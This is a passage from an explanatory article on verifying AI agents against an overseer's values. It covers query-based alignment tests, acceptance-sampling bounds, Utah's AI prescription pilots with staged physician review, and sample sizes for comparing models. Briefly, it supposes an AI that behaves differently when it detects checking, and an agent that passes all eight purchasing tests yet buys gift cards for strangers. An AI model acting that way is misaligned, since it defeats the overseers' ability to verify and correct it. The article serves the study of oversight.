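Every pair of a best and a worse action gives one such constraint, and software removes the ones that follow from others. A robot that satisfies the remaining constraints will choose only actions that are best for the person, even if its weights differ from the person's. For example, multiplying all three point values by ten doesn't change the robot's choices. The inequality is strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would score every action equally and could choose any of them.

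In the grid, two questions are enough to check the robot against the boundary. In each, the robot chooses between two routes. The first checks that it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the second that it would rather cross white squares than water. In randomly generated grids, tests built from such choices made no errors.

The same reasoning applies to the linear spending boundary described earlier, in which the acceptable sum depends on how reversible and how helpful a purchase is. The company can offer the agent four purchases priced at the boundary:

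| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Useless, no refund | $20 |
| Useless, full refund | $126 |
| Very helpful, no refund | $316 |
| Very helpful, full refund | $2,000 |

If the agent's own limit is also linear in these qualities and the agent asks for permission all four times, it never exceeds the boundary anywhere in the grid, because the gap between two flat surfaces is always largest at a corner. An agent that asks about everything would also pass, so the company should add four slightly cheaper purchases that the agent ought to make without asking.

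The agent answers these eight questions, so they take none of the overseer's time. The overseer is needed to map the boundary, which took about 100 ideal judgments in the linear case. The company can then test any number of agents without mapping it again, as long as the boundary doesn't move.

### When a constant number of queries is enough

The number of queries needed usually depends on the number of features and on what the tester can ask. One query is enough if the robot can report its reward weights, but if it can report only the reward it assigns to particular situations, the tester needs at most one query per feature. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can be enough however many situations there are, even if the reward function isn't linear.

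For this, the person must know the reward of every situation, and the robot must be rational, meaning it always picks the best action according to some reward function. The tester must be able to build artificial environments and see what the robot would do everywhere in them. The guarantee then covers all environments with the same situations and the same reward function, including ones with different actions or consequences.

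In the test environments, the robot can either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst situations. Suppose a situation is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay if the gamble has a 55% chance of the best situation, and should gamble if the chance is 65%. If it does both, its own value for the situation lies between 0.55 and 0.65. One environment sets the chance slightly below each situation's value, and the other sets it slightly above.

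Counting this test as two queries understates the work, because each query reveals the robot's whole plan. With 1,000 situations, the tester inspects nearly 2,000 choices. The test still needs fewer queries than learning an unknown reward function, which takes a number of such queries that grows with the logarithm of both the number of situations and the required precision. A robot that fails the test may also behave acceptably, because the proof covers only robots that pass.

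### When people can't write their values down

An overseer's values are implicit when the overseer can only answer questions about cases. In that case, the tester first has to collect the overseer's preferences and build the constraints from them. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator, where each question is about which of two paths a car should take.

With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests used six questions, which software selected from 100 preferences the simulated human had given. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 preferences. In an initial pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

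Inconsistent answers could explain some of that gap. If each of six answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that the test has at least one wrong constraint. The researchers' method can leave out pairs whose estimated difference in value is small. For the overseer with a $200 threshold, this would mean testing the agent only at sums with fairly clear answers, such as $52 and $776. An agent that buys at $52 and asks at $776 would pass, but its limit could be anywhere between those sums.

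The assumption of rationality is harder to do without, because it allows a few answers to predict behavior in new situations. An agent that treats gift cards differently from everything else could pass all eight purchasing questions and still buy gift cards for strangers. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features, though they argue that an approximate match could still be useful.

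If a tester can only watch what an AI does and assumes nothing about why, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. An AI that acts wrongly at random 1% of the time would still get through 100 observations without an error 37% of the time. The tester can only put an upper limit on how often the AI misbehaves.

### Counting clean cases

Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of goods, a procedure called acceptance sampling. If an AI behaves unacceptably in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no unacceptable behavior in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

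p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A clean run of 100 cases therefore leaves a limit of about 3%, and a clean run of 500 leaves about 0.6%. A few failures raise the limit:

| Unacceptable cases found | Upper limit from 100 cases | Upper limit from 500 cases | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 628 |

Allowing no failures keeps the test short but rejects many good AIs. An AI that misbehaves once in 1,000 cases would pass the 299-case test only 74% of the time. It would pass the 628-case test, which allows two failures, 97% of the time. The company should fix the number of cases and allowed failures in advance, because an AI that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass.

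This kind of test doesn't require a map of the boundary. In the earlier example of evenly spread purchases, the overseer refuses about 6% of the purchases an agent makes under a $200 limit, so a random sample of 49 would include at least one refusal 95% of the time. But the overseer still refuses 0.6% of purchases under the cautious $52 limit, so an agent with that limit would fail the same test about a quarter of the time. A failure also doesn't show what the limit should be.

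Careless answers also affect the results. If an overseer overlooks one in five unacceptable purchases, the limit after a clean run of 100 rises from 3% to 3.7%. A perfect agent would fail 63% of such tests if the overseer carelessly refused 1% of acceptable purchases. Repeating the refused cases helps here too.

Checking each new agent against the boundary takes a new sample of human judgments. For a single agent, a check with 100 clean cases takes about as many judgments as mapping the linear boundary, and the check doesn't depend on the boundary's shape. Mapping takes fewer judgments when the company tests many agents or versions and trusts the assumptions behind the short test.

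### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah that began in October 2026 reduces human checking in a similar way. The state allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards.

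That second stage ends at about the 500th or the 600th patient, depending on the report. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the stage covers 500 patients, with daily reviews. After that stage, physicians check a weekly sample.

If physicians found nothing unacceptable in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 3% when the system starts prescribing on its own. The limit would fall to 0.6% after 500 patients without an error and 0.5% after 600. The calculation should count patients rather than prescriptions, because several prescriptions for the same person are not independent.

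The definition of an error also matters. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If they disagree 4% of the time, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients is about 2%. But a physician may prefer a different cream and still find the AI's choice acceptable, so a test of acceptability should count as errors only the prescriptions the physician would not allow.

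Another Utah pilot lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the first 250 contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. It makes sense to count each class separately because good results with one kind of drug may not apply to another.

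Sampling after the initial stage can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a system issues 100 prescriptions a week, reviewers check ten of them, and the error rate rises to 5%. The reviewers would need six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, the system would have issued about 30 unacceptable prescriptions.

### Why a clean record can expire

The 0.6% limit applies to one AI and one mix of cases. If the developer retrains the model, changes its instructions or gives it new tools, the 500 clean cases come from a system that is no longer in use. They are still some evidence about the new version, but the formula doesn't measure how much. A company that wants the same guarantee for the new version has to check a new set of cases.

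A change in the cases can do as much damage, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the purchasing agent's 500 clean cases were 490 office supplies and ten software subscriptions. With only ten subscriptions checked, the upper limit on the error rate for that category is 26%. If subscriptions later make up half of all purchases, the overall error rate could be as high as 13%.

The acne pilot limits this risk by having the system treat only adults without severe acne and choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow its approved proposal and all parties to sign any amendment.

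KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes the program will eventually include patients aged 13 and up. Clean results from adults would not put an upper limit on the error rate for teenagers. He also said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but those tests could give an upper limit for current use only if the cases resembled the ones the system now handles.

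An AI that can tell when someone is checking could behave differently the rest of the time. Random checks that the AI can't predict reduce this risk, but a stage in which a person approves every case doesn't test for it.

### Which of two AIs is better?

A developer often wants to know whether a new version is an improvement. People see what both versions did with the same request and choose the one they prefer. If they choose the new version with probability p, the margin is δ = p − 1/2. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgments needed to detect it:

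n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Share of choices the better AI wins | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 53% | about 2,900 |
| 51% | about 26,300 |

The formula doesn't account for ties. In Lee's study of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, about 21% of the votes in a typical close comparison were ties. At that rate, collecting 731 clear preferences takes about 925 votes.

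Many comparisons need far fewer judgments. At the median margin among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear preferences, 26 judgments would have been enough. But six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and these typically needed about 500. Lee therefore warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as evidence that two models are equally good.

These figures assume independent judgments. Correlated judgments, such as those an overseer makes in a single day, provide less information. If any two judgments have a correlation of 0.01, 500 of them provide as much information as about 83 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts in the Arena data, where nearly every vote concerned a different prompt. A company that relies on one overseer or on repetitive requests can't assume the same. In acceptance sampling, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the limit after 500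 clean cases from 0.6% to roughly 3.5%.

Comparisons don't show whether either version is acceptable. The developer could compare the rates of unacceptable behavior instead, but small differences between low rates take even more work to detect. Telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate takes about 5,100 cases from each AI for the same 90% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why choosing the cases helps only sometimes

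Adaptive methods save judgments when locating a threshold because the cases near it are the most informative, and each answer shows whether to try a larger or smaller sum. Prompts for comparing two AIs often have no such order. If people prefer the new version 56% of the time on every kind of prompt, each judgment provides the same evidence, so using early answers to choose later prompts doesn't save any judgments.

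If an experimenter neglects one type of prompt, the whole difference between the AIs could lie in that type. The safest plan is therefore to give each type a number of judgments proportional to its share of all prompts. Lee proves that no adaptive plan can beat this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

An adaptive method can help when the difference is concentrated in a small share of prompts. Suppose the new version wins 70% of the time on a tenth of all prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is 52%, which takes about 6,600 judgments to detect, while testing only the informative tenth would take 66. If the prompts fall into ten types, Lee's rule of thumb requires at least 23 judgments of each type, or 230 in total, to find that tenth. The result would also apply only to that tenth of the prompts.

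Lee tested this two-stage approach by resampling existing votes. It did not help on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, though most pairs showed no gain.

A company comparing two purchasing agents can use software, without human judgments, to discard every request that both agents handle the same way. If one agent has a limit of $52 and the other a limit of $200, for example, both treat a $10 purchase identically. The overseer then judges only purchases between the two limits.

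Choosing which cases to check can also help when testing a single agent against the boundary, because its mistakes are likely to involve its largest purchases. For the agent with the $200 limit, the overseer would refuse about a third of the purchases above $100. Checking eight purchases above $100 would reveal a problem as reliably as checking 49 chosen at random from all its purchases. The company still needs a random sample to estimate how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary use and to catch mistakes unrelated to price.
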